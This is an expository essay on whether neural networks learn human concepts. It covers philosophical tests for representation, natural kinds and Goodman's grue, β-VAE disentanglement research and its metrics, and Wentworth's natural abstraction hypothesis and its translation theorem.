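# Do deep learning systems learn human concepts?

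## What it means for a network to learn a human concept

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which large networks of simple numerical units learn tasks from examples. Such networks now label photographs, translate and write prose, which until recently only people could do. Many people who build and study these networks assume that a network that does one of these jobs well must have acquired the concepts people use for it. Whether they are right is partly an empirical question about networks and partly an old philosophical question about whether the categories people use belong to the world or only to people.

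Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a network that tells pictures of sweaters from pictures of shoes. The network could rely on the object's shape, which comes close to defining what a shoe is, or on pleats and shoelaces, which people also treat as clues. It could also rely on a fabric texture that is typical of sweaters but that people wouldn't think to check, or on a white wall, if the photographer happened to shoot all the shoes against one. Any of these strategies can produce the right labels on these photographs, so the network's accuracy alone does not show which one it learned.

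### How a network learns from its errors

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The results go to the next layer. In an image network, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a score for each label. The units' outputs are called activations, and the pattern of activations for a given picture is the network's representation of that picture.

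Training sets the network's weights. They start out more or less random, and the network uses them to label a picture. A formula called the loss measures the error, and an algorithm, usually gradient descent, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many repetitions, the labels are mostly right. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that one of the field's canonical papers defines deep learning by the fact that the network builds its own representations, whereas engineers once wrote the features by hand. They add that in an image classifier, early layers may come to detect edges, while later ones respond to parts of objects.

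No part of this procedure refers to concepts. If every wrong label costs the same, the best possible predictor is the rule

ŷ(x) = arg max_y P(Y = y | X = x),

which assigns to a picture x whichever label is most probable given x. The rule pairs pictures with labels and leaves open how a network gets from one to the other. It also leaves open what happens on pictures that never occur: as Freiesleben notes, the optimum fixes the answer only for inputs with non-zero probability. A network that relies on laces and one that relies on the white wall can both be optimal on the photographer's pictures, and then disagree about the first shoe on a lawn. Nor do networks lack the capacity for either solution, since even one with two layers can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Which solution training produces depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer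 one solution among those that fit the data equally well. The architecture is one source of it, and the starting weights are another.

To find out what a network has learned, researchers often treat a layer's activations as coordinates. If the layer has 1,000 units, each picture is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the activations track. It often corresponds to a direction in this space, with pictures that have more of the property lying further along it. Researchers look for such directions with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations alone whether a concept applies. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the usual method. For each class k of a concept, the probe has a vector w_k and computes a score l_k = w_k · g from the activations g. One of the paper's examples is Sokoban,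 a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, where the concept might be the number of targets still empty.

### Two tests for having a concept

Freiesleben asks what concepts do rather than what they are. Someone who has a concept can use it to sort things and to perform tasks. For example, a child has the concept of addition if she gets new sums right, and may have it only in part if she can add positive numbers but not negative ones. A human concept is any concept that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. Under this broad definition, *metro* is a human concept. So is *smartphone*, though it was not one a hundred years ago, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands.

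He gives two conditions that a part of a model must meet to represent a concept. First, the part must be active when the concept applies, so a part that represents laces must respond when laces appear in the picture. Second, removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction, so without that part, laces no longer count towards "shoe". His example from science is the variable m in Newton's law of gravitation, which represents mass because a larger m leads to a larger predicted pull.

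Activity alone would be a poor test of whether a network has learned a concept, and Landau and Keren explain why with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an inner state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in bad light. The state might stand for dogs and sometimes err, or it might correctly stand for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. The correlations are the same either way. One influential answer is that what the state stands for depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Deleting part of a network to see what breaks is a crude experimental version of that answer. Probes have the same problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists detecting correlations rather than causes as one of their two main challenges. Researchers therefore often follow a probe with an intervention on the activations themselves, which *What Does it Mean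 for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats as an important check.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks for more. A state R of a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, if the system can exploit that information, if exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and if R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind this behaviour. Information has its technical sense here. The mutual information

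I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about R, must exceed zero. On its own that would be nearly worthless as a requirement, because almost everything correlates with something. A map of Toronto, in Yetman's example, carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, and nobody navigates by the ink.

Yetman's conditions go beyond Freiesleben's by including robustness. A part of a network that responds to laces in studio photographs but stops responding to them in the rain could pass both of Freiesleben's tests in the studio and still not meet Yetman's conditions. That would not rule out that the network has learned the concept, because Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. The philosopher Florian Boge describes something similar as "functional concept proxies",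 which are representations that serve a concept's function in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts.

### From shared tasks to shared concepts

In Freiesleben's reading, large parts of the field share the same reasoning for assuming that networks learn human concepts. Networks can do tasks that only people could do before, and people rely on concepts for these tasks, seeing objects in an image and grammatical rules in a text. Researchers who reason this way conclude that the networks must have developed the same concepts, and that these are located in identifiable parts of the network, such as single units, filters or layers.

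The observation is secure, and few would dispute the premise about people, but the rest is inference. Some recent work states it quite confidently. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks that learned to classify animals and cars also learned the concepts of "fur" and "car windows", a process the paper calls conceptual engineering.

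The word "must" is too strong, because one task can have several solutions, as the sweater-and-shoe case shows. Freiesleben also cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Transfer learning provides evidence on the other side. Engineers routinely take a network trained on one image task, retrain it a little on another and get excellent results from few examples. This would fail if the network had only picked up quirks of its first dataset, so Freiesleben takes it as a sign that the network's features are general and reliable. But general features need not be human ones, since a typical sweater texture is as good a guide in next year's catalogue as in this year's.

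A network could have a concept without storing it in a single unit, because the concept could be spread over thousands of units. Freiesleben finds the evidence for single-unit storage weak. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He also speculates that, among the concepts useful for pure prediction, those people do not use far outnumber those they do. If he is right, a large overlap between the concepts of networks and people would be surprising unless something singled out the human ones, the obvious candidate being the structure of the world.

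### Natural kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a category whose boundaries follow divisions in nature and do not depend on what people want or do. "Footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, is not a natural kind because its boundary depends on a person's budget. The chemical elements are the standard example of natural kinds. A chlorine nucleus has 17 protons and an argon nucleus has 18, with nothing in between, so chemists don't have to choose where one element ends and the next begins. Natural kinds also support many inferences. If we know that a lump is gold, we can infer that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and resist most acids.

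If some categories allow far more predictions than others, training any learner to predict, including a neural network, should favour those categories. How much one can expect from this depends on what a kind is.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that natural kinds such as gold and water have hidden essences. For Kripke, gold is the element with atomic number 79. A metal could look exactly like gold and not be gold, and if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, people would conclude that gold is not yellow, rather than that gold does not exist. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like this one except that the clear, drinkable liquid there is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Intuitively, that liquid is not water. The argument relies heavily on this intuition, and the philosopher Nathan Salmon has objected that it yields substantial essences only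 with additional premises that already assume them. If Kripke and Putnam are right, though, a network that learns from photographs has no access to what makes something water. Photographs from the two planets would look the same, so the network would label them alike.

Biology fits this account badly. No gene or visible trait belongs to all and only the members of a species, and evolution can alter the traits they do share. Richard Boyd proposed that many kinds are instead clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. For example, when a species relies on camouflage, animals of the wrong colour are less likely to survive and breed, so the colour stays in the cluster. The exchange of genes within a population has a similar effect. No single property is necessary for membership, and boundaries can be vague. This account suits machine learning much better, because a statistical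 learner could pick up a cluster of correlated and partly visible properties from examples, even if the mechanism behind the cluster never appears in the data.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds*, some philosophers think that many species and even many chemical elements, the standard examples of natural kinds, do not qualify, at least if a kind must have an essence. Conventionalists go further and hold that a botanist's classification matches divisions in nature no better than a cook's.

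### Green, grue and the sense of similarity

Even if the world does have kinds, a learner has to find them from a limited number of examples, and Nelson Goodman showed that the examples alone cannot determine what the kinds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents his argument, which concerns emeralds.

A thing is *grue* if it is green and somebody examines it before some future time t, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and it is also grue because the examination took place before t. A gemologist's notebook with entries for 500 green emeralds is therefore also a record of 500 grue ones, and the entries alone support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses conflict over the first emerald found after t, which would be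 green if all emeralds are green but blue if all emeralds are grue, because nobody examined it before t.

Goodman argued that *grue* can't be ruled out just because its definition contains a date. He added a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with *grue* and *bleen* as their basic colour words would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of logical form favours ours. Goodman preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have made many predictions with it and hardly any with "grue".

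W. V. Quine asked why familiar concepts work. People are born with some sense of similarity, by which two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the latter two are both grue. Quine thought no learning could start without this sense, and that it matches the world tolerably well because natural selection shaped it through long trial and error. In the passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he credits evolution only insofar as the sense of similarity fits regularities in nature, and he expects science to move away from it towards better standards. Colour shows why better standards are needed, since things of the same colour strike people as alike but science finds no deep similarity among them.

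A neural network has no such ancestry, but it faces the same problem. Infinitely many rules fit any finite training set, so the network needs an inductive bias to favour some over others, as Quine thought people need an inborn sense of similarity. The bias of a particular architecture may not resemble the human one. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a file from a directory that bears the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, places Quine's problem among those that successful AI must evade rather than solve. Deep learning has more or less done that, since engineers get networks to generalise without first deciding which categories are natural. Freiesleben suggests that if networks learn human concepts anyway, people may also form their concepts by solving prediction problems, without a special inborn gift for finding kinds.

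### Three claims that come apart

The idea that networks share human concepts because those concepts are natural kinds combines three claims: that the world has privileged categories, that human concepts track them, and that trained networks find them. *Natural Kinds*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, summarises a realist argument for the second claim, that thinkers whose categories match real groupings can expect to reason better about reality. This makes some match between human concepts and real groupings likely, but it does not show that every human concept is a natural kind, and applying it to networks would take further argument.

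Human concepts do not always match natural kinds. The word "jade", for example, covers two minerals, though many people might take it for one. A network given chemical measurements of jade carvings might well sort them into two groups. It would then have learned the two natural kinds but not the human concept of jade. Similarly, biologists now believe that reptiles do not form a natural kind.

In the husky and wolf example, the error lies in the network. Huskies and wolves differ in ancestry and build, and people tell them apart by looking at the animals. The classifier relied on snow, so it learned neither the natural difference nor the human concept, although its labels would match people's on photographs of wolves with enough snow.

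Sweaters and shoes are not natural kinds on any strict account, since they exist because people wear clothes. A network could still sort them by shape and laces, much as a shopper does, and pass both of Freiesleben's tests. So a network can learn a human concept even if the world has no privileged categories, which is unsurprising when people chose the labels it trained on. Agreement between a network and its human labellers is therefore weak evidence for natural kinds.

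Four views give these claims different weight. The first is that a few independent factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate the data, and that a network can recover each of them in a separate part of its representation. The second is that the structure of the world leads very different minds, human or artificial, to the same concepts. The third, more sceptical view is that networks often predict well from features that people do not use, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner has connected with Goodman's grue. The fourth is that good categories depend on their users' purposes and data, so that, as John Dupré argues, many ways of classifying the same things can be equally legitimate.

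## The view that networks can recover independent factors of variation

A photograph of an apple depends on a few quantities, such as the apple's position, size and colour and the direction of the light. Each can change while the others stay the same, although a change in any one can alter thousands of pixels. Bengio, Courville and Vincent built a research programme on this observation in *Representation Learning* (2012). They called such quantities factors of variation and argued that a good representation should disentangle them, so that each factor has its own part of the representation. If only the light moves, for example, only the part for its direction should change.

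Bengio and colleagues thought that a network might find the factors without labels, because the factors tend to vary independently of each other and only a few of them change from one moment to the next. If a network can detect these statistical patterns, and if the factors behind everyday images are the ones people have words for, then the network will learn human concepts such as position and colour.

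### What separation was supposed to achieve

Many image classifiers learn features that ignore whatever is irrelevant to their task. A network that names fruit, for example, may discard the fruit's position, which a robot would need to pick it. Bengio and colleagues objected that engineers often can't tell in advance what will be relevant, particularly if one network is to serve several tasks. They therefore recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

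They expected this to help with transfer between tasks. Naming fruit, picking it and judging its ripeness depend on different but overlapping sets of factors, so a network that has separated the factors for one task can reuse them for the next. A new task should also need fewer examples. Suppose objects come in 10 positions, 10 sizes and 10 colours. A learner that treats each of the 1,000 combinations as a separate pattern needs examples of most of them. If colour has its own dimension, what the learner finds out about red objects in one position also holds in the other nine, and it should handle combinations it has never seen.

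People could also read such a representation and edit an image by changing one number in it. In an example from *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), switching the variable for an object's category makes a small change to the representation but a very large one in pixel space.

The evidence at the time was indirect. Bengio and colleagues cited two transfer-learning competitions that representation-learning methods won in 2011, but winning does not show that the networks had separated the factors. They also left open what training objective would produce the separation.

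### The β-VAE

The best-known answer came from Google DeepMind and builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained on unlabeled images. The first network, the encoder, turns an image x into a short code z of, say, ten numbers. It outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number, which is then drawn at random from the bell curve with that mean and variance. The second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the code.

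Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained the pair to maximise

L = E_{q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] − β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction: it is high when the decoder, given the codes that the encoder produces for x, assigns a high probability to x. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes for this image, and p(z) is a fixed prior in which every dimension is an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. For a single dimension it equals

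½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is zero if μ = 0 and σ² = 1. A dimension with these values for every image is pure noise and carries no information to the decoder. An informative dimension needs a mean that depends on the image and a small variance, and both add to the penalty. For example, μ = 1 and σ² = 0.01 cost about 2.3. With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and with β = 4 the same information costs four times as much.

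Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a β above 1 would align the code's dimensions with the factors. A higher β penalises the code more for carrying information, so training favours the most compact code that still allows a good reconstruction. If the images come from independent factors, a code with one dimension per factor is compact because no two dimensions repeat the same information. If β is too high, reconstructions blur, factors that affect only a few pixels disappear, and a code with too little capacity for all the factors has to mix them. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later variant that eases this problem by gradually increasing the code's capacity during training.

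The hypothesis has a gap, because economy explains why dimensions should not overlap but not why they should match position or size in particular. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, remarked that nobody had made explicit why the penalty should work. They showed that, averaged over the training images, it splits into three parts:

I(z; n) + D_KL(q(z) ‖ ∏_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j D_KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

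The first part is the mutual information between the code and the identity n of the image, so penalising it makes the code lose detail. The second, the total correlation, is zero when the dimensions are statistically independent across the dataset. The third keeps each dimension close to its bell curve. Chen and colleagues credited the β-VAE's success to the total correlation. Their β-TCVAE puts the extra weight only on that part, and it separated the factors better while still modelling the images well.

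Learning independent dimensions is not enough to recover the factors of variation. Higgins and colleagues noted that older methods such as principal component analysis also produce independent dimensions, which generally do not match the factors. A later theorem showed that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot determine which factors are the right ones.

### Hearts, ovals and squares

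Higgins and colleagues tested the β-VAE on computer-generated images, so that they knew the factors behind each one. Each image shows a heart, an oval or a square at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, in one of 6 sizes and at one of 40 angles. There is one image for every combination, which makes 737,280 images.

In a β-VAE with ten latent dimensions and β = 4, one dimension tracked horizontal position, one tracked vertical position and one tracked size. Two tracked rotation, roughly as the sine and cosine of the angle, and the other five became noise. With β = 1, nearly every dimension mixed at least two factors.

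Higgins and colleagues also devised a score. The program picks a factor, such as size, and draws pairs of images that share the same size but differ at random in everything else. The encoder produces a code for each image, and a linear classifier predicts the shared factor from the absolute differences between the two codes, averaged over many pairs. If size has its own dimension in the code, that dimension hardly differs within a pair, so the task is easy. The β-VAE scored 99.23% and the ordinary VAE 61.58%.

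However, principal component analysis scored 84.9% on the same test, well above the ordinary VAE. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the score does not measure whether each factor has a single dimension of its own, so a classifier can do well by combining several dimensions. This may explain the high score for principal component analysis.

None of the β-VAE's five informative dimensions was dedicated to shape, although shape is the factor in this dataset closest to an everyday category. Chen and colleagues treated shape as noise when they scored codes for the same images, so a network could get a perfect score without distinguishing a heart from a square.

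### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the mutual information gap. For each factor v_k, it takes the dimension that carries the most information about the factor, subtracts the information that the runner-up carries, and divides by the factor's entropy H(v_k), which is the most that any dimension could carry. The score is the average over all K factors:

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_{j(k)}; v_k) − max_{j≠j(k)} I(z_j; v_k)] / H(v_k),

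where j(k) is the best dimension for factor k. Horizontal position, for example, has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. If the best dimension carries 4 bits about it and the runner-up 0.5, position contributes (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.7 to the average. If two dimensions instead track the two diagonals of the image, both carry the same information about horizontal position and the gap is zero, even though the code as a whole contains as much information as before.

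The gap also shrinks when a factor legitimately takes up two dimensions. The β-VAE's code for rotation would score close to zero, since its sine and cosine dimensions are about equally informative. To compute the FactorVAE score, a related measure by Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih, researchers hold one factor fixed, find the dimension that varies least, and check whether it is the same dimension each time they fix that factor.

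### A definition from symmetry

The trouble with rotation suggests that "one dimension per factor" is the wrong definition. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, took a different one from the way physicists use symmetry. Their example is a grid with a single object, which can move sideways or up and down and can change hue around a colour wheel. If it leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the other. These changes are symmetries in the sense that the object remains the same object throughout. They form a group G, which means, among other things, that one can combine them and undo them, and this group is a product of three smaller ones:

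G = G_x × G_y × G_c.

Let f be the map from states of this world to representations. The representation is disentangled if

f(g · w) = g · f(w) for every change g and state w,

and if it has three separate parts, each of which responds to one of the smaller groups and ignores the other two. According to the equation, moving the object and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first and then making the corresponding change to the representation.

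Each part can have several dimensions, so a representation can encode an angle as its sine and cosine together. The definition also rules out some separations. Turning a book 90 degrees around one axis and then around another leaves it facing a different way than making the same turns in the opposite order. Rotations about three axes therefore do not form a product of three independent groups, and no representation can disentangle them from each other, though a representation can still separate rotation as a whole from colour.

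However, a representation is disentangled only relative to a particular way of splitting up the group, and there can be several. Suppose the grid has as many columns as there are hues. Two moves, "step right" and "step right and advance the hue by one", are then enough to reach every combination of column and hue. The factors that match these moves are the column number minus the hue number (counting around the wheel) and the hue itself. A representation with one part for each factor passes the test relative to this split. The difference between column and hue is about as contrived as Goodman's *grue*, but the structure of the group gives no reason to reject it.

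Higgins and colleagues recognise that a split could mix position and colour. They call the unmixed split natural and assume that the structure of the world dictates it. Their definition therefore assumes, in mathematical form, that the world has privileged categories. They leave finding the natural split to future work and suggest that an agent could do so by acting on the world and seeing what changes.

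### Did disentangled codes help?

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), who invented the method, reported the first tests in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*. They trained networks on about 55% of the shape images. Every size appeared in training, but some combinations, such as small squares, did not. They then used a linear classifier to identify, from the networks' codes, which factor had changed between two images of the missing combinations. The classifier did well with codes from a network trained with β = 4 and significantly worse with β = 0.

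They also showed the original networks mushrooms, rectangles and triangles, and passed the codes through a linear map to a decoder trained on these new shapes. The average pixel error, on a normalised scale, was 0.42 for the disentangled network and 0.93 for the other. The disentangled network got position, size and rotation right but sometimes confused the shapes.

I would not put much weight on these results as evidence that disentanglement itself helps.

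The network with β = 0 had no pressure towards the prior, so the gain may come from having some pressure rather than from separated factors. The ordinary VAE would have been a fairer comparison. The first test also reuses the disentanglement score as its measure of success. Higgins and colleagues discarded the bottom 50% of runs before reporting the scores.

Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, notes that a decade later these methods still have not consistently produced representations that are useful for other tasks. However, networks trained without labels or any aim of disentangling often learn useful features that look partly disentangled. Cunningham therefore drops the requirement that one set of factors generates the whole dataset, and asks only whether the data vary independently along certain curves near a given example. So far the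 method has recovered the right factors in artificial problems where the answer was known.

Other researchers still pursue the original aim with newer image generators. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn random noise into an image under the control of 20 vectors, with a penalty when two vectors steer the same part of the process. On MPI3D-toy, a set of images with seven labelled factors, the method has a FactorVAE score of 0.931, against 0.179 for the β-TCVAE. On the simpler Shapes3D, it and an earlier method both score 1.000, the maximum.

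Chi and colleagues also tested whether the representations reduce the need for labels. With 100 labelled images instead of 10,000, a classifier using them kept 89.0% of its accuracy on Shapes3D, compared with 86.3% for the best competing method. On MPI3D-toy the figures were 75.9% and 75.7%. All the competing methods were also designed for disentangling, so the test doesn't show that any of them beats an ordinary pretrained network.

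A third line of work follows up the suggestion that a learner should act. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an object with mass m and charge q. One experiment measures the gravitational force on it, mg, and another the force in an electric field, qE. If a learner has to predict the result of each experiment alone and of both together, using no more numbers than each prediction needs, it provably has to keep mass and charge separate. It might store m² instead of m, but it can't mix in the charge. This separation depends on which experiments the learner can do. Without the electric experiment on its own, a code of m and m + q would work just as well.

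### Who chose the factors

All the scores above compare a network's code with a list of "true" factors that people wrote. For Shapes3D, the list is object size, object shape, object colour, wall colour, floor colour and viewing angle. Higgins and colleagues state in the β-VAE paper that they assume the factors are interpretable. Human judgment also affects training, because they choose β with the help of some labels or by looking at how each dimension changes the images.

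The choice of factors used to generate data affects which properties are independent in it. A programmer generating images of rectangles could use one slider for width and one for height, or one for area and one for elongation, and either pair can produce every rectangle. If she sets width and height independently, over the same range, area and elongation will not be independent, since the largest rectangles will all be nearly square. Training a network to find independent factors would then tend to favor width and height, whereas it would tend to favor area and elongation if she had used those sliders instead.

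In 2016, Higgins and colleagues gave a network pictures of an amoeba with four arms whose lengths changed in linked pairs. The network used one dimension for each pair, plus one that worked as a switch, so it followed the two factors in the program that generated the pictures rather than the four arms a person might name. Success on such benchmarks shows that a network can recover independent factors that people have built into the data. This is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence about what networks learn from images nobody designed.

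Outside the benchmarks, factors are often not independent. Wang and colleagues discuss an example in which the position of a lamp and the angle of a pendulum together determine where the pendulum's shadow falls and how long it is. People have separate concepts for the lamp, the pendulum and the shadow, but the shadow cannot change while the other two stay fixed. Some researchers have therefore replaced the independence assumption with a model of which factors cause which.

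Bengio and colleagues gave a reason to expect human lists of factors to be good. They suggested that people have named the categories they have because of statistical structure in the world, which brains discovered and cultures passed on. Benchmarks can't test this idea, because their makers start from the human list. Photographs of real things are a better test, and the β-VAE's results on them were mixed. On a collection of celebrity portraits, it found dimensions for skin colour and for the direction of the face. It also found a single dimension that ran from elderly men to younger women, which Higgins and colleagues listed as an age and gender factor. Most people have separate concepts for age and gender, but the two may have been correlated in the collection, which would make one dimension an efficient way to encode both.

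## The view that the world forces different minds onto the same concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, extends Bengio and colleagues' idea about the origin of human categories to minds in general. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the world leads people, neural networks and other capable learners to mostly the same concepts. If he is right, a network would learn the concept of a tree for much the same reason people did, even if nobody labelled its training pictures.

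In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the details. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) use a computer as an example in *Natural Abstractions*, an outside review of Wentworth's work. A full description of the computer would track every electron in the chips. An engineer can track only the voltages, or ignore even the exact voltages and treat each chip as a logical circuit, and still predict what the computer will do.

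In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself can hold the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

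He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a mathematical one.

"Far away" matters because most details have no predictable effect at a distance. In Chan and colleagues' example, a mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction. Each of the cat's hairs also disturbs the air as it moves, but noise drowns out the disturbance before it reaches the mouse.

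Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shares Wentworth's hope but has criticised his mathematics, makes a similar point with a box of gas. Suppose someone has to predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. With near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enough computing power, they could calculate it exactly. With substantially less, they can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends on the average energy per particle. The same is true of a much cleverer mind, so it too would need the concept of energy or something equivalent. Soares and Wentworth hope that *tree* and *window* are a little like *energy* in this respect.

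A natural abstraction need not be a natural kind in the strict sense. Chan and colleagues think cars are probably natural abstractions in the same way as trees, although philosophers disagree about whether artefacts can be natural kinds.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite several kinds of evidence for convergence in *Natural Latents*. Among people, they point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so a baby must have narrowed down what the word could refer to before hearing it. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but their shared biology could explain it just as well as the structure of the world could. Wentworth and Lorell also cite human-interpretable structure in neural networks and similarities between different networks. Other researchers have developed their own hypothesis from those similarities. However, networks trained on human pictures and text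 may have learned some human concepts because of that choice of data.

### When is a latent variable natural?

Wentworth and Lorell ask when two minds with different internal concepts are guaranteed to be able to translate between those concepts. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same data. The data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of measurements. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every pair of values of X₁ and X₂, but they may use different latent variables, the unobserved quantities used to explain the data. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay from the same research programme, Alice thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of a loaded die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network.

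A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires the two parts of the data to be independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Once we know Λ, seeing X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂, so Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common. Redundancy requires each part on its own to determine Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

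*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) describes a small dataset with a latent variable that meets both conditions exactly. A fair coin flip picks the topic, animals or tools. Each word in the data is then an independent random choice between two words from that topic, *cat* or *dog* for animals and *hammer* or *saw* for tools. With two words as the two parts, the topic is a natural latent, because either word is enough to identify the topic, and once the topic is known, the first word doesn't help predict the second.

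The first word would also work as a latent variable, but not as a natural one. It satisfies mediation trivially, because once we know the first word, learning the second can't add to what we know about it. But it fails redundancy, because if the second word is *dog*, the first could be *cat* or *dog*, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. A variable that always has the same value satisfies redundancy, since either word determines it, but fails mediation because it leaves the link between the words unexplained.

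### The translation theorem

Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that both their latent variables satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's,

Λ_A = g(Λ_B),

whichever mediating latent Bob happens to use, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. In other words, anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of Alice's.

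Redundancy is enough because it gives two functions with f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = Λ_A. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities can only always be equal if neither varies. If each had an even chance of being "animals" or "tools", for example, they would disagree half the time. So fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

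In the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ always satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too. Together, these two requirements are redundancy.

If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, and the two differ only in how they label the same information. If only Alice's latent is natural, it may be possible to derive hers from Bob's but not his from hers. For example, Bob might store the first word, which determines Alice's topic but can't be recovered from it.

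### A coin with an unknown bias

Real data seldom meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. Let Λ be a latent that satisfies mediation except for ε_med bits of leftover dependence between the parts. Let Λ′ be a latent that each part determines to within ε_red bits. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two runs are independent given the bias. For Λ′, Wentworth and Lorell use the median of the first run, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often.

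Carol can usually infer this majority from the second run alone. She can estimate the bias from 1,000 flips to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. The probability of that is about 0.06, and her uncertainty in that range is close to one bit, so her average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits; the exact figure is 0.058. By the theorem, the uncertainty about the majority given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin. The same bound holds for any other latent that fully explains the link between the two runs, including one inside a neural network.

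The majority is not a natural latent, though, because it fails mediation. A first run with 900 heads has the same majority as a first run with 550, but the two lead to very different predictions about the second run. The first and second runs share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only about 0.9 of them. The exact bias accounts for all of them, but no finite run determines it exactly. Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to recover from each run but leaves more of the shared information unexplained.

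A March 2025 version of the paper used a looser definition, which required only that leaving out any one part of the data would lose no information about the latent, and gave a weaker guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell switched to the strict definition when they believed they had proved that a strict natural latent exists, at least approximately, whenever a loose one does. That proof had a fatal flaw, according to a correction in the online version of *Natural Latents*, and the problem is still open. The strict theorem still holds, but it may cover fewer cases than they had hoped.

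### From the theorem to trained networks

The assumption that Alice and Bob agree on predictions is strong. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would have disagreed with people about a wolf on a beach. The theorem still allows Alice and Bob to learn from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world, but they must agree about X₁ and X₂ and on how to divide the data into those parts.

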